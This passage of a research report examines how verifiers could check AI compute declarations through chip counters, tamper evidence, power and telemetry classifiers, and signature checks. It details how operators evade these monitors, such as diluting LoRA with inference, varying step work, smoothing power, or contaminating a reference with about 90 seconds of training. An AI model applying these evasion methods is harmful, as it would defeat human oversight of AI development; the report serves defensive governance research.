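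These results show that other work on the chip changes the timing, but they don't show how well a verifier could catch an operator trying to cheat. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for calling an answer suspicious and don't report how often the tests miss violations or raise false alarms. They present the tests as rough indicators and don't claim that the tests would withstand a determined opponent.

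The main objection is that the operator's own hardware runs the tests, so the verifier can't be sure which chip produced the results. Monfared and colleagues propose using tiny rounding differences to identify the model of chip, which would make it harder to substitute a different kind of processor. This can't distinguish one H100 from another, and they accept that an operator might run the tests on a different chip of the same model. That is a serious gap for compute declarations, because a large operator may have thousands of identical chips and could run the tests on idle ones in place of busy ones.

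A verifier could make it harder to falsely declare chips idle by testing all the supposedly idle chips at once. An operator that had declared 7,200 chips idle would need roughly 7,200 free chips to answer on time. The test wouldn't reveal what the busy chips were doing or find chips that the operator had never declared.

### Building the counter into the hardware

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for building checks into AI hardware. It uses "hardware-enabled mechanisms" to mean governance tools that rely on functions embedded in that hardware, including some that need only new firmware or drivers. To account for compute, a protected meter on each chip would record the chip's activity, and the chip would sign the measurements. The verifier would receive each chip's public key beforehand, so it could confirm which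 chip produced each measurement.

The argument for securing counters on the chip starts from the fact that people can copy code and data freely but can't copy chips. A few companies design and manufacture almost all advanced AI chips, so a change at those companies would reach most future frontier training. It would affect few other electronics, since high-end AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced as of 2023. A signed compute total reveals much less than an inspection of the model or its training data, so honest operators have less reason to object.

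O'Gara and colleagues also think governments might accept less restrictive export controls if they could verify how buyers use the chips, but say the checks might first have to be extremely reliable. They recommend starting the research before anyone knows exactly which rules it will support, because new hardware takes so long to reach the market.

Ansari compares three designs for the meter. The cheapest would adapt the counters already on the chip. Ansari considers this design the weakest against a dishonest operator because the counters are accessible through firmware, but thinks it would suit domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

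A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor all instructions and data going in and out. Ansari favours this design for international agreements. Engineers would have only one boundary to protect, but an attacker could focus on it too. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

The remaining design spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls until the operator gets a new licence. Even 10,000 of these circuits would use only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. However, because they are spread out, they have no single enclosure to protect them.

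Even if each chip kept a reliable count, the verifier would still have to add the counts up correctly. Some operations don't count towards the legal total, such as the recomputation that the European Commission excludes. The verifier also has to know which chips took part in a run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could identify each other cryptographically and encrypt the data they exchange, which would help establish which ones were connected. The system would also have to allow for failed chips being replaced.

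Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If the leading chip companies started at the end of 2026, enough would be in use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips without the meters could still train models.

### What happens when the operator owns the chip

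An operator may keep a chip in its own building for years, with nobody watching. Nvidia's confidential mode isn't meant to withstand an owner who opens the chip's packaging and probes the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That reassures a cloud customer worried about a curious employee more than it reassures a treaty verifier, because a state with hundreds of thousands of chips can ruin many of them while its engineers learn how to carry out the attack. Researchers have also published practical attacks on several kinds of trusted hardware, some of them cheap.

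The danger is greatest if an attack on one chip also works on others. If a technician had to alter each chip separately, and each took one working day, 7,200 chips would take one person about 29 years. A large company could hire enough technicians, but it would have to keep them all quiet. O'Gara and colleagues warn that having to alter chips one by one gives less protection to limits on how many chips can connect, because an operator might need to compromise only a few devices.

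Someone could also tamper with a chip during manufacturing or shipping. Attestation makes it harder to pass off a counterfeit as genuine, because the counterfeit lacks a valid key. It offers much less protection against someone inside the factory who can copy keys as the chips receive them. A state that manufactures its own AI chips would control this whole process, so a foreign verifier would need an independent way to examine the chips.

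For these reasons, Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find later. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear agreements on a similar principle. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes this from hardware that responds to tampering by erasing its secrets or destroying itself, and notes that evidence of either approach working in practice is limited.

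Visible traces are enough to deter Shavit's covert adversary, but someone has to look for them, for instance by inspecting randomly chosen chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, but it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor chips continuously.

Inspectors would also have to deal with innocent failures. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single false attestation failure could condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and a seal might break during an ordinary repair. Even when the tampering is real, a broken seal doesn't show which readings the operator changed. The verifier would have to discard everything the chip had reported since its last inspection and find other evidence of what the chip did during that time.

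## Can disguised training be recognised from telemetry or power draw?

An operator that lists part of a training run as inference, as in the running example, can still account for every chip and every hour. To catch this, a verifier needs readings that differ between training and inference even when the operator tries to make them match. Researchers have studied readings from three places: counters on the chip, a probe on the cables that power it, and a meter on the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

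### What training looks like from outside

A training step has three parts on each chip: the forward pass, which inference also needs; the backward pass, which takes more computation; and the optimiser update, which changes the parameters. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly drops. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this drop was the clearest sign of training in its recordings.

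In a large training run, the chips also work in step, all computing and then all exchanging updates. They draw close to full power while computing and can drop close to idle power during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents power readings from a production run that show these swings. A cycle can last from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together, the swings add up. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while exchanging updates.

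Inference has two stages. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits about as busy as training does. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. A server handles many requests at different stages, so its power draw usually has no steady rhythm.

A single snapshot of how hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 kinds of non-training AI work on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training. A detector has to use how readings change over time.

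### Detecting training that nobody has disguised

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that ordinary Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. They took each reading once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

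The researchers cut the readings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variability and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not, and was right 98.2% of the time. They also tested each chip model with a classifier built without data from that model. Accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%, so a verifier may not need fresh examples for every new chip.

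All this depends on the counters' readings being genuine, and Monfared and colleagues warn that whoever controls the host computer can forge them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the operator's software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200 to measure changes in its current. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

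The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models absent from its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256, so a much slower instrument might be enough. The verifier would still have to attach and guard the probes, and the example run would need 29,000 of them at one per chip.

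The probe's result may not carry over to a working data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only while a model was reading prompts, not while it was writing answers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One flagged all the declared prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it, but missed every window of a training job that shared the chip with inference. Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording settings, so this wasn't a repeat of the original test. But a verifier who built a detector in a laboratory and installed it in an operator's data centre would face the same kind of change.

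Metering the whole building's power supply would take far fewer instruments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in simulation, because companies keep facility-scale power data private. It adapted the model of training power in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which was built to study electricity grids. In that model, a training cycle takes about a second, and heavy computation takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against measured power. In each simulated data centre, one large job used 90% of the peak power and smaller training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference.

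Training's rhythm produces a peak at one frequency in the power signal, but the peak wanders as chips slow down or overheat. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm and only 23% of runs with a moderately wandering one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving tone. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, picks one frequency in each frame, and looks for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

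score = (total contrast − total frequency change) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of how strongly the power varies at the chosen frequency relative to the typical level in that frame. The method subtracts one point for every one-sixteenth of a cycle per second that the chosen frequency changes between frames. A slowly drifting rhythm therefore scores higher than random fluctuations, whose strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame.

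This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training when the threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows without training. A fairly simple meter that takes two readings a second is enough, as long as each reading averages the power over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second smooths out a pattern that repeats every second, and detection falls to about a third.

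The method searches for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues largely support that choice, having found most of the variation in their production readings in cycles lasting about 0.3 to 5 seconds. In the power trace that Jensen and colleagues used, however, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. A verifier can search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

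### How many alarms would be correct?

An accuracy of 98.2% doesn't mean that 98.2% of alarms are correct. That share depends on how common training is among the windows the verifier examines. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). Suppose a verifier applies it to 10,000 windows from a service declared as inference, and 1% of them are really training:

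| | Training | Not training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 303 | 402 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,597 | 9,598 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about a quarter, are correct. In the study, 97.4% of alarms were correct, because well over half of the runs were training.

False alarms would also be a problem, because there would be too many for any inspectorate to investigate one by one. If 29,000 chips ran only honest inference and the verifier checked each one every 30 seconds, a 3.06% false-positive rate would produce about 2.6 million false alarms a day.

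Repeated observation solves this if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one window doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. A 100-day run provides plenty of windows, so the verifier could raise an alarm only when a chip's activity looks like training in three windows in a row. It would still catch 96.7% of training but flag only about 0.003% of other work. If 1% of the work were training, 99.7% of alarms would be correct.

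But some errors repeat. If an inference service resembles training, the classifier may flag it in every window, and requiring three failures won't help. In the worst case, the 3.06% of non-training work that triggers alarms is always the same work, and only about a quarter of the flagged jobs would be training, however long the verifier watched.

Kimpson and colleagues found errors of this kind in simulation. They tested five loads that trained no model, including a chip's own power-control cycle and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Three detectors that used more features than the tone-following score alone each labelled at least 97% of every load as training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. This would spare inspectors from repeatedly investigating the same machine,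 but any exemption would also cover training with the same rhythm.

If a facility's declaration allows it to train small models but not large ones, detecting training doesn't show that it broke the rule. The verifier also has to know which run caused the alarm and how large it was, and can't determine that from the rhythm of the telemetry or power draw alone.

### When the operator disguises the training

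Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of devising disguises and then rebuilding their classifier with examples of those disguises. They tested 20 families of disguise, including ones that keep chip utilisation low, imitate other software, mix training with inference, or spread the work over several chips. A classifier built only from honest examples could fail badly, and one disguise evaded it every time. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

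A real operator might use a disguise the verifier has never seen. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the missing family. Average accuracy was 92.2%, and 15 of the 20 families scored at least 90%. The four that spread training over several chips scored at least 99.6%, partly because the chips still had to exchange data.

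The lowest detection score was 43%, for a white-box evasion, in which the operator knows exactly how the detector works. The operator hid low-rank adaptation (LoRA) by mixing it with a large amount of inference. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When the operator hid training of the full model, white-box evasion lowered detection only to 87%.

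The 43% figure is therefore more worrying for a rule about fine-tuning than for one about runs of 10^26 FLOP, since building a frontier model from scratch means training all its parameters. But none of the four multi-chip disguises came from the white-box round, and no test used more than eight chips, so the study doesn't show how well an operator with full knowledge of the detector could hide a large run.

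Gargiulo and Kulp also found diluted LoRA the hardest to detect. They made 680 recordings of four disguises, and again tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for diluted LoRA. The optimiser update took up about 1% of each five-second diluted LoRA recording, so it barely affected statistics computed over the whole recording.

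Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that detects a single brief dip in current with the low-frequency pattern of an update. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%, which suggests that the disguise had left a visible trace and the original classifier's method was poorly suited to finding it. But they designed the rule for the disguise they tested it on, so the 98% doesn't predict how well it would work against a new one.

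A second sensor can also expose a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari measured one desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket during their tests. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer used 68 to 80 watts more than its graphics chip reported. Some disguises raised this difference to between 180 and 230 watts by giving the main processor extra work. The wall meter's reading included the power used by that processor, which the graphics chip's counters didn't cover.

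Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight types of disguise at data-centre scale and at various strengths, 46 settings in all. Their method detected at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The most effective type varied the amount of work in each training step, which breaks up the rhythm, and its strongest form hid 73% of windows.

A day contains 288 such windows, so Kimpson and colleagues combined them. For each window they calculated p, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and turned it into a multiplier:

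multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier converts each window's score into a factor, which is 5 if only 1% of innocent windows would score that high and about 0.7 if half of them would. It multiplies the factors together as windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If innocent windows are independent, an honest operator has at most a 0.1% chance of ever triggering the alarm. In a simulation of 2,000 days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

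Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of the 200 simulated runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Of the 26 it missed, it would never flag 25, however long the verifier watched, because their windows looked so much like innocent ones that the multipliers tended to shrink the evidence.

### What a disguise costs

Gargiulo and Kulp found that their disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The table converts these speed losses to extra time to make them easier to compare with the figures from Kimpson and colleagues.

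| Disguise | Source | Extra time or computation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | Gargiulo and Kulp | 39–126% more time | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | Gargiulo and Kulp | 64–72% more time | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | 93–128% more time | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | 51–226% more time | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |
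| Random idle time between steps | Kimpson and colleagues | 159% more time | 76% of five-minute windows |
| Varying the work in each step | Kimpson and colleagues | 93–267% more computation | 27–45% of windows; at least 87% of runs within a day |

Varying the work in each step doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same computation. Some updates then use far more examples than others, and larger updates bring diminishing returns. In the approximation that Kimpson and colleagues use, the progress from one update is:

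progress = B ÷ (B + N)

B is the amount of data in the update, and N measures how much the adjustment varies from one batch of data to the next. They estimated N at about 14 small batches for their model. At that value, an update that uses 100 small batches takes ten times the computation of one that uses 10 but makes only about twice as much progress.

In tests on a real model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens, one version of this disguise needed 267% more computation to match the quality of honest training, and the other needed 93% more. Tuning the training settings reduced the 93% only to 81%. The version that needed less computation was harder to detect.

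If the 93% overhead held at frontier scale, hiding the training of a model that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP would take 1.93 × 10^26. The operator would have to run its 29,000 chips for 193 days instead of 100, or find another 27,000 chips. A company in a close race might not accept that delay, but a government that cared enough about secrecy might. The estimate is uncertain because frontier models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters as the one tested.

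Measurements of the time lost by mixing training with inference may overstate the loss for some operators. Gargiulo and Kulp treat the inference as a decoy, so they count all the time spent on it as lost. But if an AI company mixed hidden training with the inference it already runs for customers, much of that time wouldn't be wasted. Rahman and Tajdari argue that dilution is uneconomic at frontier scale, but their argument is weaker for a company with a large chatbot business than for one that only trains models.

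Smoothing the power draw may add even less overhead, and data centre operators have lawful reasons to do it. Regular swings of many megawatts can damage generators, so grid operators limit how quickly a data centre's demand may change. Jensen and colleagues built a battery system for a rack of chips that spreads an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. Choukse and colleagues wrote software that runs extra arithmetic when the chips are less busy and slows the main job by less than 5%. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*, a Microsoft blog post (BrijeshW, 2025), describes a feature in Nvidia's GB200 chips that keeps power above a minimum and limits fluctuations.

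Kimpson and colleagues accept that a battery large enough to flatten the load completely would hide the rhythm of training from a meter on the building's supply, though they did not simulate one. The verifier could instead place a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

If the smoothing happened inside the chips, both meters would record the steadier power draw. In the simulation, raising the power during quiet phases didn't hide training at any setting tested. That is encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real training across many chips. A verifier would want that test to include chips with smoothing switched on.

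### Should the verifier assume the operator knows the detector?

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round "a disaster scenario for governance". They compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator, stealing the classifier, and designing its training to defeat that classifier. This description is reasonable for a national regulator that keeps its classifier secret. The regulator would have failed to protect the classifier, and could respond by changing it.

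Between rival states, the operator would probably know from the start how the detector works. A government is unlikely to let a foreign rival attach a secret device to its most valuable computers. It would want to check that the device doesn't collect military or commercial secrets and that the rival hasn't rigged it to produce false accusations. Both governments would therefore have to inspect the detector, so the operator wouldn't need to steal its design. Kimpson and colleagues normally assume that the operator knows the method, its settings, the alarm threshold and the meter's specifications.

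There is a stronger case for assuming white-box evasion in a treaty, and then even the 43% figure is too optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari's white-box disguises targeted the previous round's classifier, whose detection rate fell as low as 6%. The 43% and 87% figures come from a newer classifier, which they rebuilt using other white-box examples. A national regulator could make such an update in secret. But if a treaty required both sides to approve each update, the operator could study the new version before the verifier used it. Rahman and Tajdari say more white-box rounds are needed to find out whether detectors become more resistant or an operator with full knowledge can always evade them.

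Secret sampling schedules offer a partial solution. Both sides would know how the detector works, but only the verifier would know which chips it will check and when. An operator that knew the schedule could train between checks. Suppose an operator trains on a chip for one hour a day without disguising it and runs honest inference the rest of the time. If the verifier checks that chip at ten random moments a day, and its detector always recognises undisguised training, the verifier has a 35% chance of catching the operator on the first day and a 99% chance within ten days.

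Random checks therefore force the operator to keep its disguise running all the time and accept the full overhead. They add little to a meter that already records continuously, and a disguise that always defeats the detector would pass every random check.

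## Is it safer to check work against a recording of what was declared?

A classifier built from examples of training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. The verifier can instead test whether the chip is doing the work the operator declared. If the operator says a chip is running a particular chatbot, the chip's readings have to look like that chatbot's, and any other pattern raises an alarm.

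Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed this approach because they doubted that ordinary classifiers would work between rival states. The verifier would build its classifier on its own chips and software, which might be quite different from the operator's. A state could also disguise its training, even if doing so took much more time or hardware. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20%. Slowing training to match inference would take twice as long or twice as many chips, which they think a government might accept.

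Their alternative works like this:

1. The operator runs a permitted workload, such as inference with a certain model on 128 chips. An inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that nothing else is running.
2. The inspector records the chips' power draw, network traffic or other outside readings.
3. The inspector gives up access to the code. From then on, the verifier only compares new readings with the recording.
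4. If the readings stop matching, the inspector looks at the code again. The operator may have broken the agreement, or it may have started a permitted workload that nobody has recorded yet.

Kimpson calls this a signature check and the recordings of permitted work its reference. The check needs no examples of cheating because it learns only how the declared work behaves and flags anything outside that range. A cheat also has far fewer ways to pass, because hidden training must resemble one particular workload on one particular set of chips, while it can fool a classifier just by not resembling training.

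With this method, the operator reveals less than it would if inspectors could always read its code. Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's readings to depend very little on what users ask. An inspector could therefore record the readings while watching a model answer questions about sports, then use that recording to check the model's later work on national security.

### Testing the check on one chip

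In November 2026, Kimpson, who had found no earlier test of a signature check that used sensors outside the chip, published one. The test used 23.4 hours of current recordings from a probe on the power supply of a single H200. All the AI work came from a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden by alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference on the same chip, making the step timing irregular, adding padding, or lowering the power limit.

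Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 statistics for each, describing the pattern of the current but not its strength. Kimpson then trained an isolation forest on the windows from declared work. This method builds 500 decision trees that split the windows at random until each one is separated from the rest. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate, so it gets a higher score, and the check flags any window that scores above a threshold.

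The forest flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, although the data used to fit it included no training. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on recordings from a separate day. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five in a row were flagged. That day included 188 complete training episodes, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, which alternated with declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds for episodes that set off a new alarm. Another 47 began while an alarm was already on, and Kimpson counted those as caught.

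The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test day included only 28 minutes of answer writing without hidden training, and no prompt reading. With so little data, the true rate during answer writing could be as high as about six false alarms an hour. The one false alarm came during the 8.35 hours of idle time. At that rate, 7,200 idle chips would produce about 860 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need much longer tests before using the check on a large cluster.

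Kimpson also built a classifier from labelled examples of training on the same chip. It caught all 188 episodes too, and its weakest result on any disguised run was 76%. The signature check therefore did only slightly better than a classifier under ideal conditions, but unlike the classifier, it needed no examples of training.

### Loud and silent failures

A signature check depends on its reference, which has two parts. The fit is the set of recordings from which the forest learns what declared work looks like. The threshold set is a separate group of recordings of declared work, which the verifier uses to decide how high a score must be for the check to flag it. Keeping the two separate is useful because a model tends to give lower scores to the data it learned from than to new data of the same kind. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the threshold set scored above it.

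Either part of the reference can be wrong without anyone cheating. For example, an operator might declare that its chips read prompts, write answers and sit idle, but the inspectors might record only the answer writing. Kimpson tested this kind of mistake and found that the result depended on which part of the reference was incomplete.

| Work in the fit | Work in the threshold set | Detection of training run alongside inference | Response to declared work | Failure |
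|---|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work | Answer writing and idle time | 100% | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Answer writing only | Answer writing only | 100% | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Answer writing only | Answer writing and idle time | 0% | No alarms | Silent |
| All declared work | Answer writing and idle time, plus 18 windows of training | 0% for the hardest run | No alarms | Silent |

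In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work. When both parts contained only answer writing, the monitor treated idle time as a violation and raised alarms during nearly all of it. The monitor was useless in that state, but the verifier would soon notice and could record the missing work.

In a silent failure, the check misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. This happened when Kimpson added idle time to the threshold set but not to the data used to fit the forest, so idle windows got high scores. Because at most 5% of the threshold set may score above the threshold, those scores raised it from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also stopped flagging prompt reading, which was missing from the reference and should have caused a loud failure.

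The verifier can't tell this broken monitor from a working one by watching it, because neither raises an alarm during declared work. If 100 days pass without an alarm, the operator may have been honest, or the inspectors may have made a mistake on the first day.

### How 90 seconds of training can blind the check

The operator's own chips produce the reference, so a dishonest operator could try to corrupt it by training while the verifier is recording. Anomaly detectors are known to be vulnerable to contaminated examples of normal behaviour, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites earlier research in which such examples shifted what a detector classified as normal.

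Kimpson added windows of undisguised training to a threshold set of 340 windows, about 28 minutes in all, without changing the fit. The hardest hidden run to detect was one in which training and inference ran on the chip together and neither paused for the other. The check flagged every window of that run when the threshold set was clean, but none after Kimpson added 18 training windows.

The number 18 follows from the 5% rule:

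18 ÷ (340 + 18) = 5.03%

The rule allows the highest-scoring 5% of the threshold set to be above the threshold, on the assumption that they are unusual but honest. Training scores higher than nearly all declared work. If the set contains 17 training windows, they make up 4.8% of it, so the top 5% still includes some declared work. With 18 training windows, or 90 seconds of training, training fills the top 5% and the threshold rises to training's scores.

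Nothing alerts the verifier, because a higher threshold makes the check flag declared work less often. The verifier might even take the drop in false alarms as a sign that the recording was good.

Trying harder to avoid false alarms makes the run easier to hide. It takes only 4 training windows to hide the run if the rule allows 1% of the threshold set to score above the threshold, compared with 38 if it allows 10%.

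If the data used to fit the forest also contains training, the forest learns to treat training as declared work. When full fine-tuning (training that adjusts all of a model's parameters) made up 7% of that data, the check flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run but still flagged all LoRA training. For the run that shared the chip with inference, detection reached zero only when training made up 60% of the data.

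This result suggests that the check could become too permissive without any cheating. If an agreement lets the operator fine-tune small models on the same chips, the verifier would have to include that fine-tuning in the reference, and the check might then accept prohibited training as well. Kimpson used the same small model throughout, so a much larger training run might still stand out. But the check looks best suited to chips that the operator has declared for inference only.

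### Making a recording the verifier can trust

Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording of both the fit and the threshold set while the operator is unable to train. Comparing work with the recording is of little use unless the recording is genuine, just as checking a warhead against a template requires a genuine template. But Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to be sure that the code they are reading is the code the chips are running, and Scher and Thiergart don't know how much access that would take. They suggest that inspectors could live on site with limited contact with their home country, which would protect the operator's secrets but wouldn't help the inspectors spot a hidden process.

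Kimpson says that Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware. The operator would then not control the recordings, but signatures from the verifier's chips would have to carry over to the operator's. One of the main reasons for using a signature check was to avoid that kind of transfer.

The recording should also cover several days. In a small exploratory test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of answer writing on a single day. On average, these references flagged 29% of answer writing from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The main reference drew on several days and flagged 0.6% of answer writing on the test day.

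The verifier then has to test the finished check, because a lack of alarms doesn't show that it works. One way is to run a declared workload that was left out of the reference. If the check raises no alarm, its threshold may be too high. Another is a positive control, which tests the check on activity the verifier knows is training. The monitor that failed silently because of idle time flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, so a single positive control would have revealed the problem.

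However, a verifier who uses only undisguised training as a control could wrongly conclude that the check works well. After Kimpson added the 18 training windows, the check still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training but missed every window of the hardest hidden run. Undisguised training looks very unlike declared work, so most of it still scored above the raised threshold. Hidden training that shares a chip with inference looks more like declared work and scored below the threshold.

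Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they test whether patients have developed antibodies to a drug. In *Immunogenicity Testing of Therapeutic Protein Products* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a false-positive rate of about 5% for the initial screening test, with the cut-off based where possible on samples from people who have never taken the drug. Some of these people have the antibodies anyway, so the laboratory should identify and remove their samples before setting the cut-off. The FDA also warns that controls made from strongly binding antibodies can make a test seem more sensitive than it is, and it recommends a weak positive control for routine use.

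A laboratory can identify contaminated samples by how they react with the drug, but a verifier has no equally dependable way to find training in a recording. Kimpson suggests screening recordings with a classifier built elsewhere, but the candidate classifier, from Gargiulo and Kulp, mistook declared prompt reading for training. The operator, unlike a patient, may also be trying to contaminate the recording.

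The weak control carries over more easily. The verifier can mix known training with the operator's declared inference and check that the monitor still flags the training. But the verifier then has to imagine how an operator might hide training and make examples of it, which is the work a signature check was supposed to avoid. Because the examples are used only to test the check, a disguise the verifier overlooked may still be caught, but the verifier can't be sure the threshold is low enough to catch it.

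### An alarm means undeclared work

The signature check can't distinguish between kinds of undeclared work. In Kimpson's tests, hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI computing all had similar scores. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip did undeclared non-AI work, while the classifier raised no alarms. The check also flagged every window of a run that performed the steps of training but discarded each update, so the model never changed.

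If the agreement requires operators to declare all their work, these alarms are correct, but they don't prove that anyone trained a prohibited model. The technical report *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* describes anomalies in nuclear safeguards as normally having innocent causes, which is why inspectors follow a separate process to work out what each one means. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors review the code, but they leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm.

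Much of the burden will come from frequent changes to the declared work. Every new type of workload with its own signature needs another recording and another period of access to the code. A company that serves many models and updates them often could have inspectors in its data centres almost constantly. Kimpson tested the declared work of one model and doesn't know how the burden would grow with more models. Each addition to the reference also widens the range of readings that the check accepts, which presumably gives anyone hiding training more readings to imitate.

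Scher and Thiergart had clusters of many chips in mind, but Kimpson used a single chip. Nobody has shown that the method works when one probe covers several chips, or with models thousands of times larger. The only evidence for whole data centres comes from simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, whose detector also sets its threshold from declared work. A corrupted recording could probably raise that threshold in the same way.

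The disguises in Kimpson's test didn't adapt to the detector, and they didn't include LoRA diluted with inference, which was the hardest disguise to detect in the earlier studies of classifiers. Even without it, the margin was small. The threshold for the complete reference was 0.629, and resampling the recordings used to set it gave values as high as 0.641. The lowest-scoring window of the hardest hidden run scored 0.658, only 0.017 above the highest resampled threshold. An operator that knew how the check worked could adjust its training to close the gap, and Kimpson's results don't show how much less efficient that would make the training.

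## How much hidden computation can a power meter rule out?

A classifier or a signature check can show that a chip is doing the wrong kind of work, but not how much work it did. If an operator declares 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that used 10^26, only the total is false. The operator is training openly, so its power draw should look like training. To check the total, a verifier might measure the energy the chips used and divide it by the energy each operation uses.

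Estimating computation from power draw doesn't work well, because the energy used per operation varies and the operator controls most of the factors that affect it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work this uncertainty allows, using measurements from Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100.

### Why energy doesn't fix the number of operations

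A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. The cost of one operation is roughly:

energy per operation = activity × capacitance × voltage²

Activity is the share of the circuits that switch, and capacitance measures how much charge they need for each volt. Clock speed doesn't appear because a faster clock increases power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion. It affects the energy per operation only indirectly, since faster clocks usually need a higher voltage.

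The number format makes the biggest difference to the energy used per operation. When Kimpson and colleagues changed only the format, an operation on 32-bit numbers used 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers. These were the most and least energy-intensive formats they tested.

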